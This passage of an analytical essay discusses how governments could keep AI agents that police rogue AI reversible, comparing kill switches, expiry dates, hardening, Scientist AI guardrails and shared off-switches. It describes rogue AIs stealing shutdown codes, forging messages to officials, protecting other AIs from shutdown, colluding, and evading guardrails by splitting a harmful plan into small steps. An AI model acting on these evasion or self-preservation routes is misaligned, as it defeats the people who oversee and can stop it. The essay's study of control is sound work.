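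An off switch that works today may fail after an update. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) describes a group of logistics agents that must stop sending deliveries into a closed region. As the group changes, the component that people know how to stop may no longer control the deliveries. The paper recommends that every update preserve an authorised way to stop them, and that restarting require new authorisation. If AI police rewrote their own detection methods, as the invented agency's did, each change would require a check that the authorised way to stop them still worked.

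Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done, which is another reason for police agents to back up machines before changing them.

A rogue AI might also find and use the kill switch for the AI police, as Vermeer warned about digital vermin. It could steal the shutdown code and turn the police off just before an attack.

Splitting the code among several people would reduce this risk. Suppose one official holds it, with a 10% chance that an attacker steals it and a 10% chance that nobody can reach her in an emergency. Now suppose five officials each hold a part, with the same chances for each, and any three parts are enough. The chance that an attacker steals enough parts would be below 1%, and so would the chance that too few officials can be reached. These figures assume that the thefts are independent of each other, and likewise the failures to reach officials. But an AI that could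 fool one official with a forged message might fool the others in the same way.

All these switches work only if the police accept the order to stop. A corrigible AI would accept it, but Rost notes that researchers do not yet know how to guarantee corrigibility in a system capable enough to resist. The experiments in which models protected other AIs from shutdown are a reason for caution. Even if the AI did not resist, the company selling it might. The company would lose money if a government dropped its police agents, and it could lobby against the change, fund sympathetic candidates or warn the public about what might happen without them.

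### Living without AI police

Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to fail the fourth test eventually. They think essential infrastructure and markets will depend so heavily on AI that shutting it off, though still possible, would risk collapse, while people lose the skills they would need to take over. They compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm.

The comparison with power grids also suggests that a government might need AI police and still be able to replace a particular force. People can't do without electricity, but they replace power stations, change suppliers and rewrite the rules for grid operators without interrupting the supply. With AI police, a second supplier's agents could take over one region's networks at a time while the first supplier's agents kept guarding the rest.

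Switching suppliers works only if the second supplier is ready. A government that looks for one during a crisis may find that the other companies have left the market, or that their agents have never worked on its networks. To keep one ready, the government would have to pay two suppliers for years, and a finance minister would eventually question the expense. The two suppliers' models might also share the fault that made the government want to switch.

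AI police also differ from the grid in that rogue agents would take advantage of any interruption. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) discusses a similar difficulty with destroying the world's electronics to stop a dangerous AI. If civilisation recovered, the problem "would probably appear again". Withdrawing the police while any rogue agents remained would probably bring back the threat too.

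The faster rogue agents multiply, the less time people could safely keep the police switched off. In the earlier illustration, 100 surviving copies grew back to 10,000 in about 66 days. If people switched the police off to inspect them, there would be about 160 copies after a week and 800 after 30 days. A week's inspection every year would be tolerable. Dismantling the force and training people to replace it would take much longer than 66 days, so the government would need some other protection in the meantime. If the copies doubled every hour, switching the police off even overnight would be too dangerous.

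Hardening ordinary computers would therefore make AI police easier to remove as well as less necessary. If it lengthened the doubling time to 40 days, people could switch the police off for four months before the number of rogue copies passed 800.

Institutions could lose the capacity to return to human control, even if no rogue agents were left. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that institutions could fall below a threshold from which they never recover. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, and the best of them leave. Below the threshold, rebuilding human expertise means paying for years to train people who do the job worse than the AI already doing it. That never looks worth the money in any single year's budget, so the rebuilding would not happen even if nobody forbade it.

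In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and rules reserve attention for high-impact problems. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of real institutions, so they are weak evidence about timing. The argument about budgets is more convincing, although a bad enough scare might persuade a legislature to pay. Sahoo's remedy is deliberate inefficiency, which includes setting aside money for long-term work that cannot be spent on crises, and having people keep making important decisions themselves so that they don't lose the judgement to make them.

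### Lost skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

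Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

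With the AI tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was not clearly different from their rate before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined from using it.

The study does not prove that AI caused the drop, because it was observational and the two groups of patients differed. The centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795), because the suspension of Poland's screening programme made room for more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced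 adenomas barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about attributing the drop to AI alone. Romańczyk, who ran the study, called the result a surprise and partly blamed overreliance (Fortune, 2025).

The study also leaves open whether the doctors would have recovered their skill if the centres had removed the AI, which matters most for reversibility. If the drop was real, they still kept nearly four-fifths of their earlier detection rate. A force of veteran security analysts might likewise manage without AI for a while, though less well. A force whose veterans had retired and whose younger staff had never worked without AI would find it much harder. The Polish study included no trainees, so it can't show how much harder.

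Practice could prevent some of the loss. Aviation has long had trouble with pilots who rely too much on automation, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A police agency could switch off its own AI each month and have its analysts hunt planted copies of a rogue agent. The agency would then know how much its staff had forgotten while there was still time to retrain them.

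### Expiry dates and the ratchet

Governments often make emergency powers expire unless they are renewed. The early Roman Republic appointed dictators to take command in an emergency for at most six months. According to tradition, they gave the power back for some three centuries, but the limit worked only while the dictator depended on people who expected him to leave. Sulla, and later Julius Caesar, each had an army behind him and held the office without the limit.

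In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and shrank only partly afterwards. Some agencies and legal precedents survived, and the public had become used to a larger government. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, which turns in one direction and catches before it can turn all the way back. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's related warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand.

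Governments have reversed some wartime expansions and kept others. American federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but it was back to about 11% by 1948. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. But employers still deduct income tax from Americans' wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war.

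Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure, and the police were still asking for them five years after the war. A motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his, and in 1951 the judges in his case criticised the practice. A new government abolished the cards the next year. Britain could reverse the measure because people could see the abuse, a court and a government were willing to act, and nobody needed the cards to stay safe.

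Governments give up most of their emergency powers, but Higgs can still be right about the powers they keep. Suppose AI police may enter 100 networks in normal times, and an emergency raises this to 600. Afterwards, the legislature takes back 80% of the increase, which leaves 200. If five emergencies each add 500 networks and the legislature takes back 80% each time, the police end up able to enter 600 networks in normal times, as many as at the height of the first emergency.

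AI police would also not face some of the pressures that shrank wartime governments. Wars end on a known date, but rogue agents do not surrender, and a stored copy might start running again at any time, so officials could always argue that the emergency was not over. In 1945, American soldiers and their families demanded a quick return home, and AI agents would not create that kind of pressure. The main pressure might be financial, since the chips that run AI police could do other profitable work.

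The effect of an expiry date depends on who can extend it. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 40 times. By contrast, a surveillance power in the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, needed a new vote in Congress to continue. Congress extended it several times but failed to agree on another extension in March 2020, so it lapsed. This suggests that extending the powers of AI police should require a vote by a legislature that does not run the force. The legislature would also need advice from a source other than the police, or its votes could become as routine as the president's renewals.

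### How the risk could add up

Yearly renewal protects people only while they are able to refuse it. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose each renewal carries an independent 5% chance that people permanently lose the ability to take the authority back. The chance that the handover is still reversible after *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% after 20 years.

The risk would probably grow as people became more dependent. In the last column of the table, the assumed risk is 0.5% in the first year and rises by 0.5 percentage points each year, reaching 10% in the twentieth.

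| Years | Still reversible, constant 5% risk | Still reversible, growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 93% |
| 10 | 60% | 76% |
| 20 | 36% | 34% |
| 30 | 21% | 9% |

If the risk grows over time, the arrangement looks safer for the first ten years but is much more dangerous by the thirtieth. Officials who judged it by its early record would be too confident, and their most dangerous renewals would come after the longest run of apparent success.

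Lowering the yearly risk would help a great deal, since if it stayed at 1%, about 82% of cases would still be reversible after 20 years. Monthly drills, a second supplier and separate switches for separate powers could all lower the risk, though nobody has measured by how much. Voting less often would not help if the risk comes from dependence, because dependence would keep growing between votes.

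The risk may also vary between countries. Suppose half of all countries have safeguards good enough to eliminate the risk, while the other half face a constant 10% a year. The average risk in the first year is still 5%, but about 56% of countries could still reverse the handover after 20 years, almost all of them countries with good safeguards. A government should therefore care more about its own institutions than about any average.

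### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian AI whose own goals would include giving up control within 200 years, a number that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. Its developers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

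Goertzel chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a permanent Nanny, which would prevent the Singularity forever instead of delaying it. The Singularity is the upheaval he expects from AI far beyond human intelligence.

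Only the Nanny could enforce the deadline. It would be more powerful than any government, and it would have orders to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals. Those technologies might include any means of removing it. Goertzel replies that the Nanny would have no reason to hold on to power. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals would not simply abandon them for selfish ones.

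That is a fair answer to the fear that the Nanny would become greedy, but the Nanny could also misread its instructions. It would have orders to help abolish disease and scarcity, and in year 200 it might conclude that leaving would bring both back. As a safeguard, Goertzel would instruct it to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He also raises the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, but his only response is "Oops."

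The choice of recipient is just as troubling, because Goertzel's Nanny would cede control to "a more intelligent AI" and people would not regain power at the deadline. Either the Nanny or people would have to judge whether the successor was safe. The Nanny could pass its mistakes on to the next ruler, while people would need to have kept the ability to judge it through two centuries of supervision. If nobody has solved the problem by then, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, which would make it another emergency power that people keep renewing.

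GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel assumes that the Nanny would be significantly easier to build. If he is wrong, the Nanny cannot give people time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve them before turning it on.

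Goertzel himself calls the idea odious. He defends it as he would defend government, as an unpleasant necessity, and challenges critics to find a realistic alternative that is less odious. His case is strongest if a single person could soon destroy civilisation with cheap technology. It is much weaker for AI police against rogue agents that commit fraud, because people can deal with such agents without giving anyone control of the world.

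People also disagree about how bad a permanent AI Nanny would be. Turchin and colleagues describe an acceptable future in which civilisation stays much as it is while AI cures diseases and prevents crime. They think this future would probably involve some type of AI Nanny. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, people in that future would be permanently disempowered if they could never change or remove the Nanny, however well they lived.

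An expiry date would be more credible if it did not depend on the AI's cooperation. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If AI police ran on such chips with three-month licences, the police would stop working unless somebody renewed the licences. Versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass the licence requirement. The licences also would not stop police agents that had copied themselves onto ordinary chips, so operators would have to prevent the agents from ever accessing their own weights.

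## Ways to get protection with less power for AI agents

Chip licences, drills and second suppliers would make AI police easier to withdraw. Governments could also try to rely less on AI police. They could make computers, buildings and even human bodies more resistant to attack, so that rogue agents do less damage. Governments could also use AI that predicts harm but has no goals of its own, or divide command of the most powerful AI among several states so that no single government or company controls it.

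### Hardening

Hardening means removing the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Security engineers use the word for computers, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies the same idea to disease, physical attack and propaganda in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He wants defenders to put more effort into protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less into hunting attackers. Hunting requires surveillance and central command, which a powerful AI could take over and use for its own attack, while protections such as air filters would be much less useful to it.

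Buterin objects that in AI 2027 the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, although medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

The scenario ends with an AI releasing a dozen viruses that spread unnoticed, then killing the infected with a chemical trigger. Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of such viruses fourfold, quick tests could cut it threefold by prompting infected people to isolate, and a modest boost to immunity could cut it 1.5-fold. The combined 18-fold reduction would be just enough to stop measles, since a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar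 genetic sequences would also make it hard for a virus to spread unnoticed.

The estimate depends on nearly everyone having the equipment. If half of all infections happened in places without cleaner air, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about sevenfold. Each person with measles would still infect about two others, so the outbreak would grow.

Buterin also expects defenders to win in computer security eventually, though he acknowledges that most experts are less optimistic. A superhuman bug-finder helps attackers most when only they have it. Once developers have it, they can fix the flaws it finds before releasing a program. They can also have an AI write a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A small, simple program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Buterin expects flaws to survive mainly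 in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify.

His evidence for this is thin and includes a chart of falling bug rates that he took from an AI-generated survey. The slow repair of PHP also suggests the transition could take a long time.

Better software would not help if an AI persuaded people that they needed no defences. Buterin proposes that people run an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages this way. Equipping everyone would take a long time, so he would settle at first for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

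Some hardening measures give AI more power than others. A filter or a verified program keeps doing the same job whatever goals an AI later has. An assistant that checks every message can influence what its owner believes. Buterin also imagines a wearable device that makes medicines and injects them as new infections appear. Whoever controlled its updates would have more power over the wearer than most police agents would.

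### Surviving an attack and winning a war

Buterin's defences work only if local authorities run physical security, including defences against drones, and are not controlled by the leading AI. That AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once or control what people read and hear. He worries that governments could get "lazy and all depend on Palantir" instead of using open-source and locally developed technology.

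Even then, he doesn't promise that people would defeat the AI, but he argues that an AI with a powerful position would not risk that position on an attack that might fail. For example, if the AI values its position at 60, total control at 100 and defeat at zero, it gains from attacking only if its chance of success exceeds 60%. Defences that lowered the chance from 95% to 50% would deter it, but they would not deter an AI that expected people to shut it down the next day, because it would have almost nothing to lose.

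Critics accept that hardening could prevent a sudden defeat but doubt that it could win the war that followed. In the AI 2027 scenario, France could make its power grid and networks impossible to hack and still lose to the American and Chinese robot armies that one AI controls. Local police forces would have the same difficulty against a national military.

A government could give different military units AIs from different companies. But this might slow its arms build-up, so a government racing a rival might refuse. The AIs might also all be misaligned, and conspire and divide the gains. Even then, an AI could gain more by exposing the others. People can offer it a contract that courts will enforce, whereas plotters who plan to lie and break the law have trouble trusting one another's promises. This strengthens the case for Brin's idea of paying AIs to inform on each other, but people would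 still have to make a good enough offer and work out which AI was telling the truth.

The military objection is serious for an AI that already commands armies, but it matters little for rogue agents that get money through fraud and run on other people's servers. The main limitation of hardening against these agents is that it takes years and does not remove the copies already running. Buterin wants to spread AI widely so that defenders can keep up with the leader, but this could also give more people the weights they need to start a rogue agent.

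### Scientist AI

Bengio doubts that defences alone will be enough. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he thinks serious danger requires an AI with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. Hardening systems changes only the environment. If AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, he considers it "almost certain" that some AIs will get past the defences, perhaps by persuading somebody to help them.

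His alternative is to build an AI without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it. LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and it wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio and other researchers set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One use is as a guardrail around a different AI:

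1. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting a program from 40 servers.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause a specified harm.
3. If the risk is too high, ordinary software around it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

Scientist AI's training differs from that of current models in two ways. First, it separates facts from claims. A model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives. LawZero would record a threat or a boast as something a particular person said, so that the AI tries to explain it rather than copy it. If imitating humans is also why models protect other AIs from shutdown, as *AI Safety* (2026) suggests, Scientist AI might be a more reliable check on police agents than today's models.

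Second, training never rewards the AI for what happens after people act on its predictions. A predictor trained only on a fixed set of past data gains nothing by distorting its answers, unlike a police agent rewarded for removing other agents.

### The 2026 safety argument

The main result so far is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under certain assumptions,

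probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

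Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a complicated plot would require the predictor to label many harmful actions as safe in a consistent pattern, which random errors would almost never form. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are based on the design, since there is no finished Scientist AI to measure.

The proof covers less than AI police would need. It leaves out harm that takes only one or two mistakes, and a police agent could wipe a hospital's records with a single wrongly approved deletion. It also excludes misuse by people, honest errors caused by missing data, questions written to deceive the predictor, and agents built on top of the predictor. Rogue agents would have strong reason to plant deceptive evidence. Bengio and colleagues also specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but do not give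 a complete method for doing so.

The blocking rule could become dangerous in an emergency. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it does not, where odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. It blocks the action if

ln(odds with the action) − ln(odds without it) > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. If α is about 1.1, the guardrail allows an action to triple the odds. When doing nothing carries a 1% risk, it blocks anything that would raise the risk above about 3%. But if an attack is under way and doing nothing carries a 50% risk, the same rule permits an action with a 75% risk of the same harm. Operators could prevent this by adding a fixed ceiling, though officials would be under pressure to raise it during an attack.

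In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will show whether the guardrail can catch real agents, including ones that hide their goals. According to the 2025 paper, more research is needed on whether the guardrail could guarantee safety against agents with hidden goals.

### Can a guardrail stop an agent that is already loose?

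A guardrail works only if the agent's actions pass through it. OpenAI could have put one around the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. But an agent that has escaped won't submit its plans for approval, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without a guardrail. Bengio similarly wrote in 2023 that knowing how to build safe AI would not necessarily prevent other people from building rogue AI.

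The companies that rogue agents deal with could still use the predictor. A cloud provider could use it to estimate how likely a new customer is to be a rogue agent, and refuse to rent machines if the risk was too high. This could cut off computing only for the copies that pay for it. People could also use the predictor to identify where hidden copies might be running, then ask the owners of those machines to delete them.

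An agent might get past the guardrail by dividing a harmful job into small steps. If each step has an independent 0.5% risk of harm and the guardrail blocks only actions above 1%, it will approve every step, even though 100 steps have a combined risk of about 39%. The predictor does not store earlier questions, so the software around it would have to record earlier steps and query it about the whole plan.

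Defenders could put the guardrail around a police agent to remove copies quickly, but that would restore much of the authority that Scientist AI was meant to avoid. The 2025 paper suggests that turning Scientist AI into an agent with guardrails might provide stronger guarantees. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also hopes to use Scientist AI as a basis for safe agents. If this works, AI police might become more trustworthy, but people would still have to decide how much authority to give them.

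Even an AI that only blocks actions gives considerable power to the people who configure it. If every payment and message passed through one predictor, a government could add "unrest" to its list of harms and stop people from organising a protest.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed something much closer to AI police. He argued that regulation would not stop every rogue AI, so humanity needed a "Plan B", and that it made sense to have smarter-than-human help against a smarter-than-human enemy. He wanted democracies to fund a network of independent nonprofit laboratories whose only mission would be to build safe defensive AIs. The rules would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance.

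He wanted several laboratories because rogue AIs cross borders, and because a single country in charge might stop being a democracy. If one laboratory's AI went rogue, the others would have AIs at least as capable. With five equally strong laboratories, the rogue AI would have a fifth of the network's strength, so under Hendrycks's condition any two of the other laboratories could outmatch it. If there were only two, each side would be equally likely to win.

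But the laboratories would also share their discoveries, and a flaw in a shared method could make all five AIs go rogue together. Like Generous and colleagues, Bengio wanted defensive methods to stay secret, which would make it harder for the public to check what the laboratories were building. He acknowledged that the defensive AIs could go rogue and that nobody knew how to build AI that was guaranteed to be safe. The network would divide human control over defensive AI, but the AI might still have as much authority as any police force.

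### Shared off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) concentrates on dividing the power to stop AI. It builds on a suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that states could deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Under MSADS, an international organisation would gather most of the chips used for advanced AI in a few remote sites, supervise the research there and monitor everything the AIs did outside. Several bodies could intervene separately:

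- The organisation could restrict a violator's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.
- A large enough minority of member states could switch off the chips remotely. The proposal suggests about 30%, though the threshold could be higher.
- As a last resort, a single state could attack a site with missiles. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

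This arrangement is meant to work even if a rogue AI or a group of governments captures the organisation. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences.

The 30% threshold favours stopping. In an organisation with 20 members, six votes would be enough. If each member had an independent 60% chance of voting against a truly dangerous project, at least six would do so over 99% of the time, while a majority of at least 11 would do so only about 76% of the time. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms. If each member had a 10% chance of voting against a safe project, at least six would do so about 1% of the time, and at least 11 almost never. Real votes would not be independent, so six allied governments could use the switch to extract concessions from everyone else.

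A needless shutdown, like any pause in AI policing, could leave hospitals undefended if their AI defences ran on the same chips. The missile option could also leave them undefended, because an enemy could disable those defences by attacking a few deliberately exposed sites. The missile option could start a war as well. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

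Like the limits Krueger proposes, MSADS would work only if inspectors could find nearly all the relevant chips. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme with about 40,000 people after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and a hidden data centre would need far fewer staff. Inspection would also get harder as AI becomes more efficient. MSADS estimates that the capability available from a fixed set of hardware may grow about tenfold a year. At that pace, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only ten in four years, and the organisation would have to monitor ordinary offices.

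MSADS would therefore be strongest against AI in large data centres. Rogue agents elsewhere would have less computing power than the organisation's own AI, but somebody would still have to find and remove them.

A government could build an off-switch without joining such an organisation. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the risk of extinction from AI, considers "Off Switch and Halt" the most viable way to avoid catastrophe. In this scenario, humanity develops the ability to shut down AI. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that an off-switch would not have to shut down all AI. He described it as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to impose strict limits if governments ever wanted to, and said the political will to do so was missing.

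Governments are still discussing much smaller steps. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for ways to verify what other countries' AI can do. The following month, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Shared reporting and verification would be useful even without a shared off-switch, and would probably have to come before one.

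### Comparing the designs

On its own, none of these designs would have dealt with the invented bookkeeping agent. Better security might have kept the agent off the 16 servers it hijacked, but its other 30 copies ran on machines it rented. A guardrail might have blocked the first false invoice if the firm had installed one before closing. Cloud providers could have used a predictor to refuse the agent new machines. An international off-switch would have been far too blunt, because the data centres that hosted the rented copies also served lawful customers. To clear the last four servers, defenders would still have needed something like the police agent with a warrant, though it would have had much less authority than a standing force.

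The table compares the designs with a full AI police force that can act without asking. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has fully built any of these systems.

| Design | Speed | Effect on agents already loose | Authority given to AI | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Years to install, but then works immediately | Slows their spread; removes no copies | Low for filters and verified software; higher for AI that screens messages or gives medicine | Usually easy, because people can replace one measure at a time |
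| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Fast once installed | Little direct effect; can help companies refuse them service | Moderate: it can block actions but not start them | Fairly easy, but the agents behind it would lose a check |
| Shared command | Slow to negotiate; a prepared switch could be fast | Strong in monitored data centres; weak elsewhere | Varies: it divides human control but may leave defensive AI with wide powers | Good while enough states can use the switch and manage without the AI |
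| Full AI police | Fastest against agents that spread quickly | Potentially strongest, if the police can find the copies | High: they can enter machines and delete programs | Hardest, especially once people depend on them |
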